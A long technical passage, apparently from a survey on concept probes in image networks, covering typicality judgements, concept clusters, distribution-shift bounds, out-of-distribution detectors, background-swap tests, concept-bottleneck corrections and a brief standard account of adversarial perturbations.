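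A linear score measures only relative closeness, so it is not necessarily a typicality rating. Researchers have to compare the scores with people's judgements to find out whether photographs close to the known examples are also the ones people consider good examples.

### Average or stored examples

Psychologists have debated two accounts of categorisation since the 1970s. In a prototype model, people compare a new item with an average of the category. In an exemplar model, they compare it with every member they remember. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, wrote both models so that they can run on a network's activations. Each starts from a weighted squared distance between two activation vectors:

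d(z, x) = Σₖ wₖ (zₖ − xₖ)²

The similarity of a photograph z to category C is then

prototype: S(C) = exp(−d(z, μ))

exemplar: S(C) = Σₓ exp(−β d(z, x))

where μ is the category's average, the sum runs over its stored examples x, and β sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. In both models, the probability that a person chooses C is S(C)^γ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the categories on offer. A larger γ makes the choice more decisive.

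The two models can disagree sharply about which photograph is the better example. Suppose a layer has two activations. Close-up cars lie at (−2, 3), distant cars at (2, 3) and photographs without cars at (0, −3). The average car is then at (0, 3), where there are no cars. With one stored example per group and w, β and γ all equal to 1, the similarities to "car" are:

| Photograph | Prototype | Exemplar |
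|---|---|---|
| At the average, (0, 3) | 1 | 0.04 |
| At the distant cars, (2, 3) | 0.02 | 1 |

Yet both models give "car" a probability of more than 99.9% for both photographs, because the alternative category is much further away. So a model can correctly predict which category people choose and still be wrong about which members of that category they find typical.

### Half a million choices

Battleday and colleagues tested the models on 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection in ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They enlarged the photographs from 32 × 32 to 160 × 160 pixels and paid 2,570 people online to sort 200 each. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 choices, or about 51 per photograph. On average, 95% of the choices matched the official label, and about a third of the photographs got a unanimous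 answer. People most often confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks.

The researchers described each photograph in five ways: its raw pixels, a hand-designed summary of its edges, the internal representation of a network trained without labels (BiGAN), and the last-layer activations of two classifiers, AlexNet and DenseNet. Both classifiers had learned the ten categories from other CIFAR-10 photographs.

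Only the two classifiers' activations predicted human choices well. In an earlier version of the work, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019), the prediction error (the negative log-likelihood) was roughly half as large with the classifiers as with the edge summary or BiGAN. The choice of image representation mattered much more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. It also limits how far the result applies to probes, because people's choices matched distances in networks trained on exactly those ten categories. A probe for "striped" usually reads a network that was not trained to separate striped things from plain ones, and BiGAN's poor result suggests that distances in such a network may fit human judgement much less well.

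The models also differed in how much they could learn from the human answers. For DenseNet, which describes each photograph with 456 activations, they compare as follows:

| Model | Weights on the activations | Fitted numbers | Fit to human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic prototype | All equal | 1 | Worse than DenseNet's own probabilities |
| Linear prototype | One set for all categories | 457 | Better |
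| Quadratic prototype | One set per category | 4,561 | Better |
| Exemplar, with weights | One set for all examples | 458 | About equal in 2019, better in 2020 |

Plain distance from a category's average, shown in the first row, did worse than the classifier's output. The models that did better used thousands of human choices to determine which activations should count. Someone who trains a probe on 50 photographs of cars has no such data, so they can only use plain distance.

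People agreed strongly on about 8,800 of the 10,000 photographs, and on those DenseNet's own probabilities matched human judgements about as well as the better models did. The better models' gains came from ambiguous photographs. For example, the best prototype model was 3% better than DenseNet and 2% better than the exemplar model at predicting people's second most common answer.

Which of the two accounts is right remains unclear. In *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (2017), based on 302,778 choices between "bird" and "plane", the same group found an exemplar model slightly ahead. The 2019 version put prototypes ahead, and the published paper calls the two comparable. Simulations in the published paper offer an explanation. With few dimensions, exemplar models did better on complicated categories, but with many dimensions and enough examples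 the difference disappeared. (Battleday and colleagues also point out that AlexNet and DenseNet learned to make their categories separable by flat boundaries, which should favour prototypes. But the weighted prototype models matched the exemplar model on pixels and edges too.)

A more basic limitation of CIFAR-10H is that participants had to click one of ten labels and couldn't answer "none of these" or say how good an example the photograph was. Nearly everyone would presumably label a sharp photograph of a penguin "bird", though few people would call it a typical bird.

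### Ratings of typicality

In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) chose 16 new photographs for each of eight categories, including bananas, pillows and teapots, and asked 30 people to rate how well each one fitted their idea of the category. They compared the average typicality ratings with the outputs of three classifiers of the time. One of these outputs was the raw category score, a weighted sum of last-layer activations, which is the same kind of number as a concept score.

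The raw scores ranked the photographs much as people did, with average rank correlations between 0.65 and 0.69. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and the rankings from two halves of the human participants had a correlation of 0.92. A classifier built on simpler image features reached only 0.28. GoogLeNet was the best of the three networks at recognising objects but was not clearly better at predicting typicality.

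Lake and colleagues also tested closeness to the training examples by averaging a layer's activations over all 1,300 training photographs of a category and measuring each new photograph's cosine distance from that average. The correlation with human ratings rose steadily with layer depth, reaching 0.67 at the top layer for both networks tested, about the same as for the scores. So distance from an average can help predict typicality ratings, even though it did poorly in the CIFAR-10H comparison. The two results are compatible because Lake and colleagues needed only to rank photographs correctly within one category, while Battleday and colleagues scored the exact probabilities of ten competing answers.

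Results varied widely around the average of 0.67. For teapots, the three networks' normalised scores correlated with the ratings at 0.38, 0.21 and 0.07, and with 16 photographs, anything below about 0.5 could easily be chance. People preferred clean yellow bananas, whereas one network, OverFeat, rated a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly. People also considered rectangular bed pillows more typical than decorative couch pillows. OverFeat ranked them the other way round, and Lake and colleagues suspect that this was because its training photographs contained few bed pillows. If so, closeness to the training examples reflected which pillows happened to be collected rather than how good an example each pillow was.

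A larger and more recent test suggests the agreement is weaker. In *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, Inbar and Golan (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which about 30 people per category picked the most and least typical of five photographs. They kept the 785 categories in which all five photographs clearly belonged. They combined five vision transformers with three ways of scoring membership: distance from the category average, closeness to stored examples, and the score of a linear classifier.

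The best of the 15 combinations used the average and a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It predicted both picks correctly 15.3% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Predicting one person's picks from other people's picks succeeded 32.75% of the time. If that is taken as the ceiling, the best combination achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement over guessing. Reweighting the activations didn't help on new data, possibly because each category had only one set of five photographs to learn from.

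The comparison between the average and the linear classifier matters for probes because the two disagree about which examples are best. The best car is in the middle of the cars when measured by distance from the average, but as far as possible from the boundary when measured by a linear score. Both are plausible. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* defines the most typical members as the extreme ones along a category's axis. Sofer, Crouzet and Serre (2015), in *Explaining the Timing of Natural Scene Understanding with a Computational Model*, found that a scene's distance from a classifier's boundary predicted how people responded when categorising it rapidly. Inbar and Golan's linear classifiers were better at recognising the categories but no better at predicting typicality, and the best average-based model was not significantly ahead of every alternative.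 Simulations showed that all 15 models made different predictions, so more data could separate them.

Vidal Pino and colleagues change the average itself. They compute it from the typical members only and weight each feature by its relevance to the category:

distance = Σₖ |ωₖ| |zₖ − μₖ|

*Global Semantic Description of Objects based on Prototype Theory* (2019) proposes this distance as a score for visual typicality. The weighting makes sense, since weight matters for "light objects" and colour doesn't. But someone first has to decide which members are typical, and if they had collected mostly couch pillows, the new average would have the same fault as OverFeat.

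### One concept, several clusters

An average is a poor guide to good examples of a concept that has several distinct forms. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, looked for such forms by training a separate concept vector on each photograph. Each vector contains the weights that best reproduce the outline a person drew around the object from a network layer's activation maps. The photographs included 3,212 outlined people, vehicles and animals of 19 kinds from COCO, and they repeated the procedure on six networks.

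In the two networks trained to locate objects, the car vectors formed three clusters, for close, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four image classifiers, only the close and middle-distance clusters appeared, perhaps because those networks had trained on photographs with one large object. The vectors for people grouped partly by activity, with separate clusters for tennis and surfing.

Concepts also overlapped, with more than 20% of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonging to a different concept. Cars, trucks and buses were hard to separate in every network, partly because the same object was occasionally labelled as two categories and "truck" covered everything from pickups to semi-trailers. A photograph of a car can therefore be very close to a known example of "truck".

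However, the three car clusters may partly reflect the kinds of scene in which close and distant cars appear, because each vector separates an object from its own background. The same car could get a different vector in front of a different building. When Mikriukov and colleagues searched for the nearest neighbours of a cat beside a laptop, they found other cats near laptops.

Clusters don't necessarily make a single vector a bad detector, either. A vector averaged from all the individual ones outlined objects less accurately than vectors for the separate clusters, but a single vector trained on all the photographs at once was nearly as accurate as the cluster vectors. The earlier example with two activations shows why this is possible. The average car, (0, 3), is a poor example of a car because no actual car lies there. But the difference between the average car and the average carless photograph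 is (0, 6), and a probe with those weights classifies close and distant cars equally well.

### Close for the network, different to the eye

Other researchers have compared similarity between photographs directly, without asking about categories. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, found that classifiers' activations predicted human similarity judgements surprisingly well but missed some of their structure. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, found that networks did no better than models built from category labels. Much of the agreement between networks and people may therefore come from grouping photographs by category, such as dogs with dogs, which is little evidence that they agree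 on which dog is the better example.

*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) shows the same gap between categories and single images. Most models' similarity ratings agreed strongly with human ratings across the 435 pairs of 30 categories, but the correlations for individual pairs of images were modest in all models. These modest correlations may be due more to the human data than to the models, since most image pairs had only one or two human ratings.

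*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested whether models that agree more with people also have features that people find easier to interpret. Models that agreed more with people on coarse similarity (judgements about broad kinds of thing) did have more interpretable features. Looking at the same image regions as people was not significantly related to interpretability (correlation 0.14, p = 0.80). Based on these figures, that comparison probably included only about six models, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

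Part-prototype networks learn prototypes for parts, such as a bird's head, and classify a photograph by how closely its patches match them in activation space. The explanation given to users is that this patch looks like that prototype. According to a review, *This looks like what?* (2025), some of the matches don't look alike to people. Even when they do, the similarity score doesn't show whether the match depends on colour, shape or both. The review suggests changing one property at a time, such as colour, and checking whether the prototype still responds. Captions written by a vision-language model would be easier to get, but they describe what that second model finds in the patch.

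Distance from an average can also reflect differences that don't affect how well the concept fits. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) averaged the activations of 100 photographs of Indian roads and scaled the result to sum to one, giving a typical pattern Q. They scaled each new photograph's activations the same way to get P, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ Pₖ log(Pₖ/Qₖ), which is zero if the patterns are identical. In two networks, photographs of Turkish roads were consistently further from the average than new photographs of Indian roads. But when they averaged photographs of sleeping cats instead, standing cats were about as close to the average as other sleeping cats.

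A road in Turkey is just as much a road as one in India. The Turkish photographs were farther from the average of the Indian ones because they differed in vegetation, vehicles and road markings, which the networks represent. The distance stayed the same for cats in different poses because the networks largely ignore pose. If the average had come from Turkish photographs, the Indian ones would presumably have been farther from it.

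*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) reports that the closer an image lies to its category's centre, the more consistently different vision models represent it. Centrality is therefore less likely to be an accident of one network. But networks trained on similar photographs could also learn the same incidental associations, such as pillows with couches.

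### Which training images a probe depends on

If closeness to examples explained a probe's score, we might hope to point to the examples responsible. For a difference-of-means probe this is simple arithmetic. Since v is the average positive example minus the average negative one,

v·z = (average of x·z over the positives) − (average of x·z over the negatives)

This resembles an exemplar model in that every stored example contributes. However, the exponential in the exemplar model shrinks with distance, while the product x·z keeps growing as z moves further in the direction of x. An example can therefore contribute most to the scores of photographs very far from it.

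A probe also depends on a second set of images, the ones used to train the network it reads. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained copies of ResNet-18 on a tenth of ImageNet and fitted probes for two concepts, "snake" and a texture in which fine detail borders on a smooth area. They used a method called TRAK to estimate how much each of the network's training photographs had influenced the probe's predictions. Then they removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most influential photographs, retrained the networks from scratch and fitted new probes.

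The probes' accuracy didn't change even after Konz and colleagues removed 10,000 training photographs, about 8% of the total. They conclude that a concept depends a little on each of many examples, not on a few special ones. If so, showing a user the handful of training photographs that most influenced a score would explain little of it.

Removing 10,000 photographs is weaker evidence than it appears, because only about 2,200 of the network's training photographs were labelled as snakes, so most of those removed must have shown something else. The probes' own training sets stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe is insensitive to the examples an analyst picks for it. The texture probe's accuracy was measured on only 20 test images, so it could change only in steps of five percentage points. That probe could also have succeeded by detecting any boundary between two surfaces,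 which nearly every photograph contains.

Some of the influential photographs also suggest that the snake probe responded to texture rather than to whole snakes. In an early layer, they showed snake-like textures. When the researchers restricted the probe to a few activations, almost all of the photographs at either end of the ranking had a honeycomb pattern resembling scales. A photograph of such a pattern may be close to the snake photographs in activation space without being an example of a snake at all.

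### An atypical chair is still a chair

Typicality is a matter of degree, but people mostly use probes to tell whether a concept is present. In every set of five photographs in Inbar and Golan's data, the one that people chose as least typical was still clearly a member of the category. A detector that treated a low typicality rating as absence would have been wrong about all of these least typical photographs.

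A detector can have high overall recall and still miss many unusual examples of a concept. Suppose, for illustration, that a chair detector finds 95% of ordinary chairs but only 40% of unusual ones, such as hanging chairs and sculptural designs. If nine in ten chairs in the test set are ordinary, its recall is 89.5%, but in photographs from a design museum it might miss more than half the chairs. Vidal Pino and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks failed to generalise to atypical images that differed substantially from their training images. Anyone who tests a detector should therefore report recall separately for unusual examples, which requires typicality ratings or at least a deliberate search for such examples.

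The opposite error is also possible. A wax banana can be yellower and more regular than any real one, so both people and networks might find it more typical than a spotted banana on a kitchen table, even though only the spotted one is real. Closeness to the average can help decide which of several real bananas to use as an illustration, but someone still has to establish that they are real.

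## Shift tests: concept scores on images unlike the training examples

A car probe trained on photographs of city streets may later have to score pencil sketches, chest X-rays or pictures from a camera with a dirty lens. This difference between the training images and the images in use is called distribution shift. Held-out images from the original collection can't show how much it harms the probe's performance.

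*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a semantic shift, the content is new, as when a classifier of 1,000 everyday categories is given a handwritten digit or a lung scan. In a covariate shift, the content is familiar but looks different, for example because the image is blurred, comes from a different sensor, or is a painting instead of a photograph.

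The two kinds of shift tend to cause different errors in a concept probe. When the content is new, the concept is usually absent, so the main risk is a false alarm. When only the appearance has changed, the concept is still there, but the probe may miss it. The new appearance may also raise or lower all the scores, so that a threshold that used to work no longer does. Content counts as new if it falls outside the network's categories, but it can still contain the concept. A striped fish from outside those categories still has stripes, so a high score for stripes would be correct even though the image is unfamiliar.

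### A bound on the error in a new collection

Few collections have concept labels, so analysts often train probes on one that does, such as Broden, and use them on another. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply a theorem about classifiers that move between kinds of data:

error on new images ≤ error on the training collection + ½d + Ω + λ

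For yes-or-no outputs, the errors are shares of wrong answers. The other terms are:

- d, the divergence between the two collections. Take any two probes and find the images on which they disagree. The share of such images may differ between the collections, and d is twice the largest difference that any pair of probes can produce. It runs from 0 to 2.
- Ω, an allowance for estimating d from a limited number of images. It shrinks with more images and grows with the flexibility of the probes and the confidence required.
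- λ, the combined error on both collections of the single probe that does best on the two together.

The proof is short if we leave out Ω. Let p be our probe and q the best joint probe. On the new collection, p can be wrong only where q is wrong or where p and q disagree. The share of images on which they disagree is at most ½d higher in the new collection than in the training collection, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. So p's error on the new collection is at most its error on the training collection, plus ½d, plus λ, the sum of q's errors on both collections.

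Nobody can check every pair of probes, so Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate d by training a linear classifier to tell from the activations which collection an image came from. If the classifier is wrong on a share ε of the images, their estimate is d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right.

If we ignore Ω and λ, a probe with an error of 5% on its own collection has a bound of 25% on its error on the new collection when the collection classifier is wrong 40% of the time, and 85% when it is wrong 10% of the time. Guessing gives an error of 50% on a balanced test set, so the bound is uninformative there when the classifier's error is below 27.5%. A classifier separating sketches from photographs would surely have a lower error than that. So d is more useful for ranking collections than for guaranteeing an error rate.

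The guarantee also depends on λ being small. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume it is, reasoning that the concept means the same thing in both collections, so one rule is correct for both. But a linear probe can follow that rule only if one flat boundary in activation space fits both collections. Sonthalia and colleagues found that concept directions from different types of image agreed better than chance only about half the time, which suggests that λ can be large. The estimate of d may also be too low, because the region where two linear probes disagree is wedge-shaped, and a linear classifier detects only differences across a single flat boundary.

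### How well the divergence predicted real errors

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements, Nicolson and colleagues' set of generated pictures of coloured and textured shapes. Each test picture contained one object. They trained probes on four kinds of image: similar single-object pictures, two sets of pictures with several objects, and abstract patterns that shared only the concept with the test pictures.

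Probes trained on the single-object pictures made almost no errors. Probes trained on the abstract patterns were 98% accurate on held-out patterns but 77% accurate on the test pictures. Even the 77% overstates how well these probes detect concepts, because each test picture has only one shape, one colour and one texture. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of shape, colour and texture, a detector that always answered "absent" would average at least 70%.

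The vectors from one of the two multi-object sets failed in a different way. They had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with reference vectors trained on the same kind of picture as the test set, but their accuracy on the test pictures was only 70%. Their direction was almost exactly right, so the threshold was probably wrong. An analyst could correct the threshold with a few labelled pictures of the test kind. The vectors from the abstract patterns would need retraining, because their similarity was only 0.47.

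The researchers then compared the estimated d for each pair of the four sets with the change in the probes' error from one set to the other. The correlation was above 0.9. It was above 0.85 when they repeated the comparison with Broden and CUB, the collection of bird photographs used for Koh and colleagues' classifier.

The second correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because two collections give only four pairings, and two of those pair a collection with itself. Any measure that is near zero for identical collections and well above zero for different ones would correlate strongly with the errors.

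The way they built the probes may also have helped d predict errors. To imitate an analyst who has no examples of the concept in the new collection, they took the positive images from one collection and the negative images from the other. A probe can separate such a training set by telling Broden photographs from CUB photographs, whether or not they show the concept. The easier the collections are to tell apart, the more likely a probe is to learn this shortcut, so d would predict errors in this set-up even if ordinary probes transferred better.

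Still, estimating d requires no concept labels for the new images. An analyst choosing among several labelled collections could reasonably start with the one hardest to distinguish from the new images.

### Two collections of ordinary photographs

The choice of image collection matters even without sketches or abstract patterns. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same scene classifier once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal, both parts of Broden.

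They first used the method from *Network Dissection* to name 123 neurons with each of two image collections, ADE20K and Pascal. For 60 of the neurons, the two names were very different. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled a pool table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal. These neurons usually didn't qualify as detectors of both concepts, because the overlap score for the other collection's concept was below the method's cutoff.

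They also trained two vectors for each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the combined data, one on ADE20K and one on Pascal. Within a vector's own collection, a random image with the concept scored higher than a random image without it 92% of the time on average for ADE20K and 88% for Pascal (this is the AUROC, where 50% is guessing). But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. For "rock", the AUROCs were 93% and 83%, and the similarity was slightly negative.

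The low similarity means that neither vector can be treated as the single direction for "rock" in this network. It doesn't prove that a Pascal rock probe fails on ADE20K, because very different vectors can classify the same images correctly. Even two vectors trained on separate halves of ADE20K might not be very similar. Testing each vector on the other collection would show directly whether it still works there.

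The collections also differ in how common the concepts are. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images. A dog detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on both collections would have 69% precision on Pascal and 7% on ADE20K, even if the vector and the appearance of dogs stayed the same.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset similar to the data that trained the network. They also conclude that the explanations hold only for images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. For someone who wants to know what is in particular photographs, the probe dataset's similarity to those photographs therefore matters at least as much as its similarity to the training data.

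### Warnings for single images

A divergence between collections can't tell a user whether one odd photograph is too unfamiliar to score. That is the task of out-of-distribution detection. Karmacharya and colleagues built a detector, SAID, from sparse autoencoders. It works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder on each of several layers of a classifier, using the classifier's own training images.
2. For every category and layer, average the features of all the training images in that category. Call this average m.
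3. For a new image, let the classifier predict a category, and compare the image's features a with that category's average in each layer: s = a·m / (‖a‖‖m‖).
4. Average s over the layers. If the result is below a threshold, treat the image as unfamiliar.

They compared this with two kinds of established warnings. Distance-based warnings measure how far an image's activations are from those of the training images, for instance from the nearest neighbours. Output-based warnings use only the classifier's outputs. One example is the "maximum logit", the highest raw category score, where a low value is taken as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Like a concept score, it is a weighted sum of activations, so points far from the training data can still score high.

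The familiar images came from ImageNet, the collection with 1,000 categories, and the unfamiliar ones from eight other collections with new content. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for telling the two apart:

| Network and warning | SSB-Hard | NINCO | Textures | Handwritten digits | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, nearest neighbours | 64.9 | 81.7 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 87.4 |
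| ViT, maximum logit | 64.2 | 72.4 | 83.7 | 58.4 | 75.3 |
| ViT, SAID | 72.6 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 56.4 | 75.8 | 97.4 | 99.9 | 87.2 |
| ResNet-50, maximum logit | 72.5 | 80.4 | 88.4 | 96.1 | 87.2 |
| ResNet-50, SAID | 64.3 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 99.8 | 89.6 |

On the vision transformer (ViT), nearest-neighbour distance was clearly a better warning than the maximum logit. On ResNet-50 their averages were equal, but distance did better on textures and digits, which look nothing like most ImageNet photographs. The maximum logit did better on SSB-Hard and NINCO, whose objects are closer to ImageNet's categories. So I don't expect distance to be the better warning for every network and every kind of unfamiliar image.

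The ResNet-50 results also show that the choice of distance measure matters a lot. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 89.4 on the ViT but only 74.0 on ResNet-50.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar images or wrongly flag many familiar ones. If the user sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, 88% of unfamiliar images also pass the maximum-logit check on the ViT, compared with 37% for nearest neighbours and 26% for SAID. If 10 in 1,000 photographs are unfamiliar, SAID would correctly flag about 7 of them but also flag about 50 familiar ones, so only about one in eight of its warnings would be right.

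The best layer for detecting a shift depends on the kind of shift. Karmacharya and colleagues found that early layers of the ViT separated textures and corrupted photographs from ordinary photographs better than the last layer did. In a two-dimensional map of the last layer's features, most corrupted photographs overlapped with clean ones. A distance check on the layer the probe uses could therefore miss a change in appearance. Overlap in a late layer might mean that the network has filtered out the corruption, in which case the concept score may still be accurate, or that it has lost detail the concept depends on.

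### Whether the active features fit the picture

Karmacharya and colleagues also tested whether the features that activate on unfamiliar images are related to those images. They had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, write a short label for each feature, such as "white and brown dogs", based on the training images that activated it most strongly. They then took 200 familiar images, 200 with new content and 200 with changed appearance. For each image, they collected the labels of the three most strongly activated features in each layer of the ViT, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each label could apply to the image.

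In every layer, the labels fitted familiar images more often than either kind of unfamiliar image, and the gap was larger in later layers. We would expect this if unfamiliar images activate features for things they don't contain.

But the same model wrote and judged the labels, so its judgements could miss a systematic error in its labels. It was also told to reject a label only if it clearly did not describe the image, which is a lenient standard. Karmacharya and colleagues' second measure is even more lenient because it counts a layer as agreeing if any one of its three labels fits. If each label had an independent 50% chance of fitting, 87.5% of layers would count as agreeing.

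Some disagreement on new content is built into the method, because these autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active for every image (128 or 384, depending on the layer), even if none of them fits the image. A handwritten digit therefore still has three strongest features, whose labels describe ImageNet photographs. The lower agreement for changed appearance is more informative, because a corrupted photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and the right label may well exist.

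### Objects on unrelated backgrounds

An image can also be unusual because it combines familiar things in an unfamiliar way. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto 260 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. They tested 35 models on the resulting 953,862 pictures.

To measure how unrelated an object was to a background, they used the weights of trained classifiers. A classifier has a weight vector uᵢ for each category i, much like a concept vector. The distance between two categories is

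D = 1 − (uᵢ·uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖‖uⱼ‖)

which they standardised and averaged over ten classifiers. For each background, they ranked the pasted objects by the distance of their category from the category of the object that had originally been there.

In all 35 models, accuracy declined steadily as this distance grew. It fell by an average of 14.5 percentage points between the closest 25 ranks and the furthest 25, with a range of about 9 to 19 points across models. Clumsy pasting doesn't seem to be the main cause, because an average decline of 9.9 points remained after the researchers adjusted for the size and position of the objects and the difficulty of each background and cut-out.

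This distance is between an object and its background, not between an image and the training examples. For example, an ordinary lamp may be placed on a coral reef. The percentages Bersch and colleagues report also don't carry over to concept scores, because they measure how often models named the right category.

The result also depends on how distance is measured. The decline appeared again with distances from linear probes on three networks pretrained without category labels. When the researchers instead compared categories by the similarity of their photographs, as measured by one of those networks, accuracy fell and then rose, ending about 2 points above where it started. Accuracy also fell and then rose when they used distances from CLIP's text vectors or the number of steps between categories in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning.

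A simple sum may explain why classifier weights behave differently. If the activations of a pasted picture are roughly z_object + z_background, the score for the object's category is u·z_object + u·z_background, where u is that category's weight vector. A background's activations probably point towards the category that usually appears there, so u·z_background is high when that category's weight vector is similar to u. As the two vectors diverge, the background stops raising the score for the object's category and raises a competing category's score instead. Real activations don't add up this neatly, but the same sum describes how a road can raise a "car" score.

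Backgrounds alone carried a lot of information. Six representative models named the missing object correctly in 13.3% of the pictures that contained only a background, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But on 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise as the object became less related to the background. This happened more often in human-related scenes than in natural ones.

In one ViT, many patches could indicate the right object even when the model's final answer was wrong. In 98.7% of these cases, the right category was among the model's top five. A rule that sometimes switched to the model's second choice, based partly on how compactly the patches for that choice clustered, corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. Bersch and colleagues chose the rule using the same pictures, so it might do less well on others. These results give some support to Goldberg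 and colleagues' practice of reading concept scores from patches, at least when the background is misleading.

### Correcting the scores by hand

In a concept bottleneck model, a person can correct a wrong concept score. For example, if the model misses a bone spur in a noisy scan, a radiologist might still recognise it and correct the score. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such corrections still improve the final prediction when images differ from the training examples.

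In Koh and colleagues' original design, once a person has corrected all the concept scores, the final classifier gets the same input for a noisy photograph as for a clean one. However, the listed concepts may not be enough for the task. With only a quarter of the bird attributes, this design identified 56% of species in clean photographs.

Newer designs avoid that loss by letting other information from the image through. A concept embedding model, for example, represents each concept by a vector that depends on the image:

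p·c⁺(x) + (1 − p)·c⁻(x)

where p is the predicted probability of the concept, and c⁺ and c⁻ stand for its presence and absence. With the same quarter of the attributes, such a model reached 74%. But when a person sets p to 1, the result is c⁺(x), which still depends on the image x. If x is noisy, c⁺(x) may be unlike anything the final classifier learned from. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning, and found that these models stayed less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones even after a person had corrected every concept.

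Their own model, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

c⁺ = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × r(x)

H(p) is the entropy of the prediction in bits, which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The image-dependent part r(x) disappears at p = 0.5, while about half of it remains at p = 0.9 and about 92% at p = 0.99. Reducing r(x) for uncertain predictions relies on the paper's observation that concept predictions were more uncertain for noisy images. On images shrunk to a quarter of their size, MixCEM was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than two earlier embedding models after a person had corrected all the concepts.

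Without corrections, MixCEM gave only modest protection. When noise affected at most 5% of the pixel values in the bird photographs, accuracy fell from about 74% to 24% for the concept embedding model and from about 75% to 30% for MixCEM. Uncertainty also doesn't reveal every shift. A shift that moves activations far from the decision boundary produces confident concept predictions, and the image-dependent part then passes through almost unchanged. Corrections also require someone who can still recognise the concept, and a radiologist can't correct a bone spur prediction if the scan is too noisy to show whether the spur is there.

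### Small changes aimed at the model

The changes so far are easy to see. An adversarial change is one that someone calculates to mislead the model, and it can be almost invisible. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, changes an image x to

x̂ = x + ε·sign(g)

where g lists how strongly each pixel value affects the output that the attacker wants to raise. Every value changes by at most ε, but all the changes push the output the same way.

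A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each with 256 possible brightness levels. Suppose changing any one value by one level changes a concept score by 0.00001. Changing every value by three levels in random directions would typically move the score by about 0.01, but changing each in the direction that raises the score would raise it by about 4.5, which is about six times the score of 0.75 that counted as "car" in the first example.

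Attacks on a classifier can change concept scores as well. A few steps of such an attack can make a CLIP-based classifier of fruit and vegetables label a photo of a lemon "tomato". As this happens, the last layer's "ovaloid" score can fall while its "sphere" score rises, although the photo still plainly shows a lemon. When the attack targets the label "banana", the "yellow" score can stay the same, as bananas are also yellow. The late-layer probes are then responding to the network's changed activations, which no longer match what a person sees.

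In the lemon example, the "sphere" score in early layers barely moved, so disagreement between early and late probes might serve as a warning. But the evidence comes from only a handful of images, and "sphere" was harder to read in early layers, so a steady score may only reflect a poor probe. The comparison makes most sense for colours and other simple concepts that early layers represent well. An attacker who knows about the check could also try to change the early scores.

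### Adding a distance check to a concept score

For a car probe, an analyst could store the activations of the training images, measure how far each new photograph's activations are from their nearest neighbours in that set, and flag any photograph that is further away than 95% of held-out photographs. In the earlier example with two activations, the photographs at (5, 0) and (1, 10) got high car scores despite lying far from the average car, and a distance check could flag both. The check should also catch many X-rays and handwritten digits, though a probe's hundred or so training images are a much smaller reference set than the ImageNet images used for the results above.

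A distance check would probably miss most of the false positives that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected, because an empty street from the same collection is about as close to the training images as a street with a car. New objects that resemble familiar ones are also hard to catch, as the SSB-Hard results show. An attack that makes a lemon's late activations resemble a tomato's may bring them close to those of real tomatoes, and a distance check in that layer would then not flag them.

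The check would also flag photographs that the probe scores correctly, because a photograph can be far from the training examples in ways that don't affect the score. For example, Theodoridis and colleagues trained pedestrian probes entirely on simulated streets, and the probes worked on real photographs. A strict distance check might have flagged nearly all of those photographs.

It therefore makes sense to look at a photograph that triggers a warning, and to label a sample from the new collection if there are many warnings. Sonthalia and colleagues could reset a threshold with five labelled images per class. Measuring the errors takes more images. With 100 labelled photographs of cars, a measured recall of 80% still has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.
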